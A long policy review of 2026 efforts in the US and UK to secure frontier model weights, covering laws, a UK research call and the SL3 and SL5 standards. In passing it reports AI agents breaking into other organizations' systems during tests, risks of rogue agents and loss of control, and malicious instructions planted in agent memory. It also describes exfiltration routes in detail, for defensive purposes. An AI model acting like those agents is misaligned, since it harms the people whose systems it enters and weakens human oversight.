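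Harrigan also wanted strategies to protect weights and core insights from nation-states. He suggested borrowing from the Energy Department's handling of Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets. These rules would fit weights better than insights, which are harder to contain.

The two chambers were still negotiating the final act in November (Defense Daily, *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*) and had no final text as of December 1. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe a push to add tighter chip export controls after a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. House leaders of both parties supported chip restrictions, though these would not help a developer secure its weights.

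Two other bills relate to AI theft. Representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act targets distillation, despite its title. The Edge Singapore calls it Congress's first significant step on that problem. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, to require more reporting of safety incidents and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

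### Khanna's letters

Legislators also examined how well companies were protecting their weights. At a hearing of the House committee on competition with China, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, testified that the United States could not protect its weights if China decided to steal them (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses*). On July 21, 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with Chinese efforts to steal technology and should devote more resources to protecting AI companies (Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026)).

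Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the China committee, then wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. According to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters story published in French translation, he sent the letters on a Wednesday, the day after Trump announced a voluntary AI agreement with technology executives. The date was therefore September 30, 2026.

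Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to weights, and for details of the companies' defenses. He argued that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity, and that theft by China could instantly wipe out the American lead. Alper adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of distillation by Chinese companies, but that few thefts of weights are known. Full answers would show whether thefts are rare or companies keep them quiet.

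Neither the five companies nor the Chinese embassy responded immediately to Reuters' request for comment. A letter from a member of the minority party does not oblige anyone to answer, but the Democrats won both chambers in November, so from January their committee chairs will be able to back such requests with subpoenas.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The law sets no minimum level of security, but the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's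 failure to follow its own framework. This makes the frameworks legally enforceable, unlike the White House commitments of 2023.

The duty to report theft is narrower. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Accessing weights without authorization or exfiltrating them counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the duty would not normally cover theft by spies, at least at first.

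New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. In the version that legislators passed in June 2025, theft of weights could count as a safety incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been harmed yet. The state later amended the law to follow California's more closely, including its narrower test for theft, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reports.

Trump and leading Republicans in Congress wanted the 2026 defense act to block state AI laws like these, but negotiators left that provision out, according to MeriTalk. Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one.

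### What a theft would trigger

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of an unreleased model from a California developer that supplies a different model to the Pentagon. The developer notices a week later, and nobody has been hurt.

Under SB 53, the company would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident, though the attorney general might examine whether it had followed its published framework. Section 6601 would not require it to do anything, and Section 1513 probably wouldn't apply because the Pentagon had not acquired the stolen model. Other rules might apply, such as those on what listed companies must tell investors. Of the AI measures, only Gillibrand's bill would clearly require the company to report the theft promptly to the federal government.

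| Status on December 1, 2026 | Measure | What it means for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | Section 6601 | The NSA must write guidance on AI theft |
| Enacted | Section 1513 | The Pentagon must set security rules for its AI suppliers |
| Enacted | SB 53 | Large developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights |
| Enacted, effective January 2027 | RAISE Act | Similar duties in New York, with faster reports |
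| Pending | H.R. 3919 and S. 3202 | Fuller NSA guidance, with reports to Congress |
| Pending | S. 4656 | Pentagon suppliers would report theft within 72 hours |
| Pending | Defense act for 2027 | No final text |
| Pending | FRONTIER Act | More incident reports, in a version still being drafted |
| Pending | Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Aimed at distillation rather than the weight file |
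| Voluntary | NSA guidance and NSPM-11 partnerships | Developers may accept or decline |
| Voluntary | Khanna's letters | Companies may answer or not |

The pending federal bills will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to introduce them again. Congress may pass the defense act in its last weeks.

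## 2024 to 2026: the British program for secure AI infrastructure

Britain has few frontier developers of its own to protect. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes the country as home to no major AI developer. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which led the British work described here, calls Britain an emerging hub for frontier AI labs in its *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026). Both descriptions can be true, since a company can employ researchers in London and train its models in America.

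A model's weights have to be wherever it runs. In October 2026 the government estimated that Britain would need 6 gigawatts of AI data center capacity by 2030, partly for secure local access to AI models, according to HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026). That is about three times the capacity of all British data centers today. An American developer that served British hospitals or ministries from these data centers would have to keep copies of its weights there, so a foreign state could try to steal them in Britain instead of California.

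### A code for everyone who uses AI

DSIT began with the broader problem of AI cybersecurity. From May 15 to August 9, 2024, it sought views on a draft code of practice based on the NCSC's 2023 guidelines. According to the UK Government's consultation, DSIT had commissioned a risk assessment and a survey of 350 British organizations to prepare the draft. The code was to cover attacks on AI systems, not attacks carried out using AI.

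DSIT's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* reports 123 responses, 80 percent of which supported the plan. The department published the final version, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), on January 31, 2025. It has 13 principles, one more than the draft, and the new one covers what to do with models and data at the end of their life.

The draft's principle on protecting assets had no clause on weights. The final version has one, which tells developers to put "proportionate protections in place" where weights or training data could be confidential. The code does not mention weights anywhere else, though several principles would help to protect them:

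- Principle 5 calls for an inventory of assets, which could reveal a forgotten copy of a model.
- Principle 6 covers access to models, separate environments for development, and limits on how fast customers can query a model.
- Principle 8 asks developers to publish hashes of any model components they share.
- Principle 9 recommends testing whether a model's answers let users work out non-public details about it.
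- Principle 12 requires logs of what users and systems do.
- Principle 13 requires secure disposal when a model changes hands.

The code does not amount to a defense against a state, because it has no provision for vetting staff, catching insiders or capping outgoing data. A developer could follow all 13 principles and still employ someone planted by a foreign intelligence service. The code also lets organizations that run AI systems consider cost and their own risk tolerance when choosing controls.

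DSIT kept the code's requirements basic because the code is for any business, in any sector, that builds, adapts or runs an AI system, and most of them have nothing a foreign intelligence service would spend millions to steal. The department also wanted to turn the code into a global standard through the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, and few companies could adopt a standard written for OpenAI. Like the 2023 documents, the code leaves frontier developers to decide how much protection is "proportionate." It is also voluntary, so the word "shall" marks a requirement only for organizations that have decided to follow the code.

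### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

Two weeks later, on February 14, 2025, technology secretary Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the new name reflects a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

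These examples all concern what people might do with AI. Protecting a model from theft is a different task, though both are usually called "security," and the new name did not by itself give AISI that task. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change." Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, according to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*. AISI also gained no power to inspect a developer's defenses, and it still tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements.

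In the announcement, the government promised that AISI would work more closely with the NCSC, the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the rest of the national security community. This matters for weight security because it combines AISI's knowledge of frontier models with the NCSC's knowledge of how states break into computers. Within a year, AISI and the NCSC were running a joint research program on weight security, though the government has not said that the renaming led to it.

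### The call for information

The UK Government announced the program on January 29, 2026, in a call for information for AI developers, data center operators, chipmakers, security companies and academics. DSIT, AISI and the NCSC had set up the program to study "secure AI infrastructure," meaning the computing environment in which companies develop and run advanced models. They wanted to protect weights and other sensitive assets, and to make Britain a trusted place for frontier AI.

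The call lists four kinds of successful attack:

- theft of models, including their weights
- exposure of sensitive data that a model processes
- attempts to change how a system behaves or to disrupt it
- damage to systems and security measures by deployed autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own)

An agent differs from the usual attacker because the organization has let it in and given it permissions. With agents on the list, the research program covered both misbehaving AI and foreign spies. A few months later, Senator Gillibrand included both in a single definition of an incident.

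The call says that attackers are likely to become more sophisticated and persistent, though it does not name any state. It asks for defenses that hold up against new methods as well as known ones. This puts the call much closer to RAND's upper security levels than the code of practice is.

The three bodies proposed eight areas of research and said the list might change.

| Area | What the research is meant to achieve |
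|---|---|
| Cross-domain solutions | Let only approved information pass between more and less trusted networks, without slowing the model |
| Trusted computing | Prove that a machine is running approved hardware settings, software and weights |
| Digital rights management | Make weights hard to copy, and confirm which weights a system is running |
| Verifiable confidential computing | Protect data during calculation, including against side channels (leaks through signs such as timing or power use) |
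| Advanced cryptography | Expose less of the model and the data while the model works |
| Monitoring of interconnects | Notice intruders and copying on the fast links between AI chips, machines and storage |
| Observability | Collect enough information from the whole system to detect and investigate a breach |
| Defenses against adversarial machine learning | Limit what a model's answers reveal about the model or its data |

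The area on interconnects concerns a weakness in RAND's cap on outgoing data. A developer can limit traffic at the edge of a cluster but can't impose the same limit inside it, because a large model is spread over many chips that constantly exchange data at very high speed. An intruder who reaches one machine may be able to move to others over the links between them.

All eight areas are technical. Better hardware can limit what a bribed engineer is able to copy, but it doesn't help a company detect the bribe.

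The government asked respondents to describe the threats they considered most significant, their defenses against them, and where those defenses fell short. For any technology they recommended, it wanted to know how mature the technology was, how much it would slow a model, and whether companies could add it to existing data centers or would have to build it in from the start. It also asked who would buy better security and how much investment the threat justified. Like RAND, the British government was evidently not sure there would be a market for the strongest protections.

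The three bodies would use answers to the call to refine the research and plan technical pilots in a controlled environment. The call was explicitly not a procurement or a competition for funding. Answers were due by February 28 and had to be unclassified, with no sensitive security details.

### An industry group's answer

The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), a Linux Foundation group that promotes confidential computing, published its response on February 27. The response describes a "trust gap" between the owner of a model and the company whose machines run it. Ordinary cloud security keeps outsiders away, but the cloud company's administrators and the software that manages its machines can often still access the weights. Contracts and certificates may forbid copying the weights, but they do not make it impossible.

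The consortium's remedy works like this:

1. The developer encrypts its weights and keeps the key in a hardware security module, a device built to guard keys.
2. The data center starts a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's operator cannot read.
3. The hardware sends the developer cryptographic evidence of exactly which hardware and software are running. Engineers call this remote attestation.
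4. The developer's key system compares the evidence with a list of approved configurations and releases the key only if they match.
5. The environment decrypts the weights and runs the model.

If a spy persuades a cloud administrator to install software that copies the weights to a disk, the evidence no longer matches the approved list. The key therefore never arrives, and the administrator has only an encrypted file. The consortium presents this as a form of digital rights management, because the model runs only where its owner permits.

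The scheme protects a developer from its cloud provider better than from its own staff. Whoever maintains the list of approved software could add a program that leaks the weights, so the developer would still need something like RAND's rule that more than one person approve sensitive actions. The consortium concedes that nobody can fully prevent a model from being copied through its answers. It also warns that secrets may leak through logs and debugging tools where the connections to AI chips lack full protection.

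It recommends treating agents as untrusted by running each in an isolated environment with few abilities and giving each a cryptographic identity tied to its code. It notes, however, that isolation does not stop an attacker from planting malicious instructions in an agent's long-term memory that take effect much later.

The consortium's response is useful on how the technology works, but it gives no figures for performance or timelines, both of which the government had asked about. The consortium also pointed out that AMD, Intel, Arm and Nvidia do not produce attestation reports in a common form, which makes it harder to check a data center that mixes their chips.

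### What followed

The government had said only that it might publish a summary of the responses, and the UK Government page for the call did not have one as of May 20, 2026. Up to December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a budget or pilot for the program. Work may be going on out of public view, particularly at the NCSC, but outsiders cannot yet tell whether the program has made any weights safer.

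In June, DSIT's hardware plan set aside £18 million of its more than £1.1 billion for related research on hardware security. The plan promotes CHERI, a British processor technology that restricts which parts of memory a program can use. This can eliminate whole classes of software flaws that attackers exploit, and it would be as useful on machines that hold model weights as on any others.

By the autumn, ministers were more concerned about agents, after OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. On October 12, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that the NCSC, AISI and the digital ministry would develop ways to contain such incidents. He also promised to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover "loss-of-control" risks and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces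 Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. It is unclear from the article whether the amendments would cover the theft of a model.

The Budget of October 28 included an additional £120 million for AISI and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate rogue agents. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists these and several other sums for AI and cyber defense, none specifically for protecting weights. AISI could spend some of its money on the January program, which lists both agents and thieves as threats, but only the agents now have a dedicated unit.

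The Data Centre Covenant, published the same day, may matter more. It sets five tests that "strategic" data centers must meet to qualify for extra government help. According to Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026), the security test includes sharing information with the NCSC and meeting cyber standards above the baseline. In return, ministers would help a data center move up the queue for electricity. That help is valuable because power shortages can stop projects. Microsoft reportedly withdrew from a planned £2 billion site in Essex after the local network operator warned that there might not be enough power until the early to mid-2030s. But the government has yet to define "strategic," and "above baseline" could mean anything from slightly stricter than the code of practice to strict enough to defend against states.

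### British and American methods compared

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Main instruments | Joint research, a voluntary code, conditions for help with data centers | Pentagon contract rules, partnerships with intelligence agencies, NSA guidance |
| Who is asked to act | Anyone who builds or runs AI; data centers that want government help | Pentagon suppliers; frontier developers willing to cooperate |
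| Where weights appear | The January 2026 call and one clause of the code | Section 1513, but not section 6601 or NSPM-11 |
| Consequence of refusing | A data center may lose its place in the queue for power | A supplier may lose Pentagon contracts, once the rules exist |

The American government has more influence than Britain's over the leading AI developers, because it buys their models and can share intelligence about who is trying to steal from them. Britain could write a stricter code of practice, but a developer that keeps its weights in the United States could ignore it. Research suits Britain better, because a developer anywhere can use a good method for protecting weights.

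The two approaches could also support each other, although no published plan connects them. One question in the British call was who would pay for stronger security, and the Pentagon could become a paying customer if it writes demanding rules under section 1513. British researchers could help develop the equipment those rules require.

Britain's dependence on American decisions became obvious in September 2026, when Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from foreign testers until American authorities judged them secure. AISI said that month that no organization outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has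 to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome," according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. If the American government hesitates to let British officials test a model, it may hesitate even more to let a British data center hold the weights. Proof that the data center can resist attacks by a foreign state would then be one of the few arguments Britain could offer.

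## 2026: detailed security standards and how far developers are from meeting them

At the start of 2026, data center operators had no agreed list of requirements for proving they could resist attacks by a foreign state. RAND's security levels outlined a defense, but not in enough detail for an auditor to test it. Between February and August, a think tank, a nonprofit task force, NIST and RAND each published something more specific.

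Three of the four start from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalog of security measures, or controls, for any computer system. Many controls have blanks for each organization to fill in. Control AC-3(2), for example, requires two people to authorize certain actions but doesn't specify which ones. An "overlay" adapts the catalog to a particular purpose by filling in blanks and adding instructions. If an AI developer fills in AC-3(2) with "copying model weights," an auditor can try to copy the weights without a second person's authorization and see whether the system blocks the attempt.

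### Where ordinary data center standards fall short

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used security standards with the needs of a data center that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. The standards include several from NIST, the international standard ISO 27001, and SOC 2, which American companies often use to reassure customers. The think tank found that these standards work well in the settings they were written for, but training clusters differ from those settings in six main ways.

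Ordinary standards concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a data center, because a firewall can inspect it there. But most traffic in a training cluster runs between the chips, over internal links where defenders cannot inspect or block it. A thief who gets inside can therefore move weights from machine to machine while looking for a poorly guarded way out.

Training also produces many copies of the model. The software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained weights, so that a hardware failure doesn't ruin weeks of work. A run that saved a checkpoint every hour for 90 days would write 2,160. RAND advised developers to keep all copies of their weights on a few monitored systems, but existing standards don't adequately specify who may open or change a checkpoint.

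The systems administrators use to manage the servers are another weak point. Each server has a small separate processor that lets staff restart or update it remotely. An attacker who takes over the network connecting these processors could spread through the whole cluster. Monitoring tools made for office networks may not keep up with a cluster's traffic, and operators who find an intruder may hesitate to shut everything down. Shutting down a cluster of 100,000 chips for a day would cost $4.8 million in lost computing, assuming an hour on each chip is worth $2.

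The other two gaps matter mostly for defending against states. Few companies make AI chips and the networking equipment that connects them, so a developer has little power to demand better security from its suppliers, and a foreign intelligence service that tampers with one product could reach many customers. Computers also give off radio signals that can reveal what they are processing. Outside classified buildings, data center standards rarely require enough protection against the recording of those signals.

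The Foundation for American Innovation recommends an overlay on NIST's controls for high-impact systems until a dedicated standard exists. It also recommends that developers treat checkpoint storage and management networks as among their most sensitive systems, and prepare response plans for stolen weights and sabotaged training. Its analysis excludes data centers that serve customers, which are harder to protect because they must constantly send out responses.

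### A draft standard for SL5

Engineers and security strategists founded the SL5 Task Force in March 2025. They want frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding that they need it. About 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers, work on the technical side. The published list of contributors includes OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA. Nobody on the list is identified as working for Meta or xAI, though the task force was still adding names. Contributors do not necessarily endorse the whole document, and their employers have not promised to follow it.

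In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) give supplementary instructions for 43 controls. They chose measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and designing chips. A complete SL5 standard would add many more controls, including most of those the Pentagon requires of cloud services that handle secret data.

In 2024, RAND saw a commercial obstacle to SL5, because a model on an isolated network can't serve customers online. The task force mainly considers a company whose AI models do nearly all of its AI research. It expects such a company to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, which would make isolation affordable. If automated research arrives late, or the company still needs customers' money to fund that research, the obstacle remains.

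| Area | Main requirements | Unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | Sealed rooms built to US intelligence standards, with interlocking doors, alarms and shielding against radio leaks | Whether a company can credibly certify its own building |
| Networks | No outside connection, and a separate area for weights with a physical limit on outgoing data | Whether long-distance links between sites can withstand a state |
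| Hardware | Chips that hide weights from the rest of the computer and run only approved code | Whether such chips will be available in time |
| Supply chain | Inspection of parts, continuous checks on suppliers, and screening of outside data | How to detect malicious data reliably |
| Staff | Five levels of vetting and monitoring, with two people present in the most sensitive rooms | Whether private vetting is good enough |

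The developer does its research on a large network that has no outside connection and may span several sites. Inside this network are "weight enclaves," which hold the protected models and the machines that train, run or study them. Each enclave must fit in a single facility. Equipment at its edge physically limits how much data can leave, so even an undetected thief could not copy the weights in a useful time. Larger amounts may leave only on encrypted drives. Where the wider network connects two sites, traffic must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose it.

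The rooms follow the intelligence agencies' rules for places where staff handle top-secret material. Phones, cameras and microphones stay outside. Inside an enclave, the racks that process protected models must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power.

Employees fill in a private version of the form that the US government uses for security clearances. At the upper levels, the company also interviews them and their references. Only people at the top level may enter the most sensitive rooms without an escort. The company screens them again every 13 months, and they accept restrictions that continue after they leave. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting can be thorough enough against the strongest states. They also ask whether the monitoring they have in mind would be legal in Illinois and in California, where several leading developers have their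 headquarters.

The task force also addresses the risk that attackers will tamper with training data. Its standards require developers to keep all outside data in a separate area until software has screened it, and to have people review at least a sample of what the software flags. But Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available screening can't stop a sophisticated attacker.

The draft puts the company's own chief security officer or site security manager in charge of approving the building. That person may be under pressure to open an expensive data center on time. The task force lists this as an open question, along with the size of the limit on outgoing data. Until it settles both, two companies could both claim to follow the standard yet have very different protection.

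### NIST's draft on the computing environment

On July 27, NIST published a draft of Special Publication 800-239, and it took comments until September 25. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, present it as groundwork for the security guidelines that the Action Plan called for. Tomlinson works at CAISI and Guo in NIST's computer security division. They adapted NIST's earlier work on scientific supercomputers, and divide the data center into four zones:

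- The computing zone contains the chips that train and run models.
- The data storage zone holds training data and finished models.
- The access zone handles customers' requests and transfers of data.
- The management zone is where administrators configure and monitor everything else.

Model weights face different dangers in storage and in use. An employee with access could copy stored weights. To run the model, the data center loads the weights into memory beside the chips. Several customers may share that hardware, and one of them might break out of a virtual machine (a simulated computer meant to keep users apart) and read another's memory. If the software doesn't clear a chip's memory after a task, the next customer may find traces of the previous one's data.

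In the management zone, an attacker could tamper with firmware, the built-in software that starts the hardware. Malicious firmware can survive after staff wipe the machine and reinstall its operating system. When developers train one model across several data centers, attackers can also target the connections between the centers.

Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging customer prompts and model outputs, monitoring access to models, and checking every request as if an intruder had already broken in. They also recommend hardware that verifies software before running it, and human approval for critical actions. They mention limits on incoming and outgoing data only as an option for some high-security data centers, whereas the SL5 draft depends on them.

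These recommendations are sensible, but an auditor could not use them to pass or fail a data center because they have no levels, numbered controls or thresholds. They also cover only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site, the building, the power and cooling systems, the staff and the supply chain to a related initiative. They warn about insiders and compromised suppliers but don't explain how to vet an employee or inspect a shipment. RAND's 2024 categories for physical access, human intelligence and supply chains contain 15 of its 38 attack vectors, so a large part of the problem remains for that initiative to address.

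### RAND's 262 controls for SL3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on August 25, 2026, is meant for sooner use. It adapts 262 controls from NIST's catalog to protect weights against organized criminals and insiders. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND initiated the work itself and funded it with its own income and philanthropic money, so the report does not set government requirements.

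RAND's total is six times the task force's 43, but SL5 is still the stricter level. The SL5 draft contains only measures with long lead times and assumes the ordinary ones are already in place. RAND's list has to include the ordinary ones, because leaving any of them out could give a thief a way in.

RAND intends developers to put the controls in place in stages within six to 12 months. A company starting from nothing would have to complete about five controls a week to finish in a year, or ten a week to finish in six months. Frontier developers presumably have many of them already. If RAND's estimate is right, a large company that still lacks SL3 in late 2027 will not be able to blame missing technology, although it could if it lacked SL5.

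### Protecting weights while a chip uses them

The three sets of requirements differ sharply in how they protect weights that a chip has decrypted for a calculation.

At SL3, as Nevo and colleagues defined it, restricted interfaces and joint approvals provide most of this protection. These measures may well stop a bribed researcher, but a state that knows of a flaw in the server's software could bypass the interface and read the weights from memory. New chips take years to develop, so a plan for the next six to 12 months has to work with hardware that developers can already buy.

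NIST's draft recommends confidential computing but does not specify what the hardware must be able to do, so a company could follow the recommendation by using a product that protects only part of the process.

The SL5 draft goes into this detail. In most computers, a central processor controls the machine and passes work to the AI chips. An attacker who takes over that processor may be able to read the AI chips' memory. The task force wants the AI chip to defend itself, as follows:

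1. The data arrives at the chip in encrypted form.
2. The chip blocks the rest of the computer from reading its memory.
3. It decrypts the data and does the calculation, running only code that carries an approved digital signature.
4. It encrypts the result before letting the rest of the computer read it.

The chip also has to encrypt everything it sends to other chips, prove its identity and settings to them, and resist physical tampering.

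Approved code can still leak weights if an attacker combines individually harmless operations in an order that gradually copies data out. The task force suggests that the chip could refuse any sequence of operations the developer had not approved, or that the developer could merge small operations into larger programs and check that none of them leaks data, alone or in combination.

Commercial chips do not yet meet these requirements. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the central processor to isolate their memory, and manufacturers do not promise protection against physical attacks. Chipmakers fix a chip's security features before they start manufacturing it, so developers that want more secure chips by 2029 have to ask for them now. When the chips arrive, developers have to test a sample, for instance by confirming that the rest of the computer cannot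 read the chips' memory, but NIST's recommendation does not include such a test.

### What the companies promise

On May 21, 2024, nine days before RAND introduced its levels to policymakers, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI (now also called SpaceXAI). The companies promised to protect unreleased weights by investing in cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders. This repeated the White House commitments of 2023, but more companies signed, and they also agreed to publish frameworks for handling severe risks.

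*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes what developers' safety frameworks have in common. Each developer names dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and tests its models for them. It also promises to strengthen the security of a model's weights as the model comes close to having one of these capabilities. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

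The promises of the five companies differ mainly in which attackers they name.

| Company | Document | What it promises for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Protection against most non-state attackers, in force since May 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Recommended levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on capability |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (2025) | Protection against a motivated non-state attacker |
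| Meta | Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Protection of the most dangerous models as far as is feasible and commercially practical |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Stronger security for riskier models, without a named level |

Anthropic has published the most detail about what it does. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that two people had to authorize access to the weights and that it limited outgoing traffic. Its promise of protection excluded state programs that specifically target the company, so it is close to SL3 at best. Under Anthropic's old policy, security that fell behind a model's capabilities was a reason to stop development. Since rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it has no significant lead over its competitors.

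Google DeepMind is the only one of the five to tie its thresholds directly to RAND's scale. It recommends roughly SL4 for models that can carry out AI research almost without humans, but only SL2 for models that would substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, objects that SL2 would not stop crime syndicates or insiders, and that a criminal or an extremist employee is the kind of person who might misuse such a model.

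Nevo also criticized OpenAI in 2025. In its framework, OpenAI foresaw models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely, but it did not commit to any concrete security measure or benchmark. Nevo concluded that the leading companies were not planning to secure their systems robustly. He directs the RAND center that promotes the scale, so he has some interest in companies adopting it, but anyone can check his claim against the companies' policies. Meta's promise is no easier to enforce than OpenAI's, because Meta decides what is commercially practical.

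### What outsiders can check

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the security of frontier AI companies at broadly SL3. RAND is more cautious in its study of algorithmic insights, saying only that most frontier developers "might" already be following the industry practices that make up the study's lower levels.

Outsiders can't determine how far developers are from meeting the standards. A published policy may require two people to approve access to the weights, but readers can't see whether the system enforces the rule or whether someone could bypass it by using a forgotten copy on an old server. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that companies without a suitable standard have to devise their own controls, so one company's "SL3" may not mean the same as another's.

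The break-ins of 2026 provide some independent evidence. The three researchers who reached OpenAI's internal code stayed well within the time and budget that RAND allows an OC2 attacker, though they may have been more skilled than the lone professional RAND had in mind. Their test is a reason to doubt that a company's general systems are as secure as its policy suggests. It doesn't prove that the weights were below SL2, because the researchers didn't reach them and a company can protect its weights much better than its code.

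Companies have good reason not to publish the details of their defenses, since thieves would read them too. An independent auditor could inspect the defenses in private and publish only the result. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field needs most, and methods for auditing AI companies ranked seventh in importance. Some of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits. They disclosed this, and RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias.

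Auditors also need someone with the power to make companies let them in. RAND has studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security standards to see what might work for AI. A list such as RAND's 262 controls would give AI inspectors specific measures to check.

### Who would pay for SL4 and SL5

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars. He proposes that the US government own them and run them with private partners, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories. The government would first build small pilot facilities that run models but don't train them. In an emergency, these could also house a model that turned out after training to be too dangerous or valuable to leave where it was.

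He gives two reasons why companies won't pay for enough security themselves. The first is that they would suffer only a fraction of the harm from a breach. If a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model to use in a future war, it wouldn't affect the developer's profits until the war began. The second is that a company would fall behind its rivals if it spent heavily on security and they didn't.

The government could instead require the same security of every frontier developer and make them all pay for it. Nevo's argument about competition supports this alternative, which would also answer the objection that taxpayers should not have to protect the property of some of the world's richest companies. But companies can't buy everything they need. Nevo wants the government to share anti-tampering technology that it has so far kept to itself, and to have the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and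 the CIA test important AI systems by attacking them every quarter. In Gekker and colleagues' survey, public-private partnerships for AI security ranked sixth for importance, one place above audits. The partnerships were meant to fund, among other things, protections that no single company could justify commercially.

Nevo's figure is a rough order of magnitude, and he gives none for SL4. Developers would probably pay for a larger share of SL4 than of SL5 themselves. A company can buy and install the confidential computing hardware and data limits that SL4 requires, whereas SL5 requires a new kind of building.

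### What the protection costs in speed

The limit on outgoing data shows how much SL5 could slow a developer down. To make stealing 1 terabyte of model weights through the network take at least ten years, a developer must limit the enclave's total outgoing traffic to about 25 kilobits per second, or roughly 800 tokens of ordinary text per second. Eight AI agents each sending out 100 tokens per second would reach that limit, so a company that wanted thousands of AI researchers could not work this way.

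Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping most of the text, including the model's intermediate reasoning, inside the enclave, since only its conclusions need to leave. If one token in 100 leaves the enclave, the same limit supports 800 agents. The protected model could also send out only brief experiment plans for less capable models to carry out on the wider network. A larger model also helps because its weights take longer to copy.

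The rules on code would also slow human researchers, many of whom work by typing a few lines, looking at the result and trying again. The SL5 draft bans this inside the enclave, where every program needs testing and a signature before it runs. Developers can still experiment freely with less sensitive models outside. But people who study a protected model's inner workings need its weights, so they would have to wait for these checks.

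The SL5 draft might make it impossible to train a model across several sites. According to Guo and Tomlinson, Microsoft is connecting data centers in different places with dedicated fiber-optic cables so that they can train a model together. The draft prohibits direct connections between enclaves in different facilities, and a shared training run would have to move its larger updates on encrypted drives. The task force speculates that some kinds of training could work with one exchange a day.

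Nevo and the task force both propose preparing SL5 now and switching it on only when a model needs it. Nevo argues that developing the tools does not in itself slow AI progress. But if a developer finds that it has already trained a model that needs SL5, the switch could take six months even if the task force reaches its goal. In the meantime, the developer would have to stop using the model or run it with defenses that a state could probably defeat.

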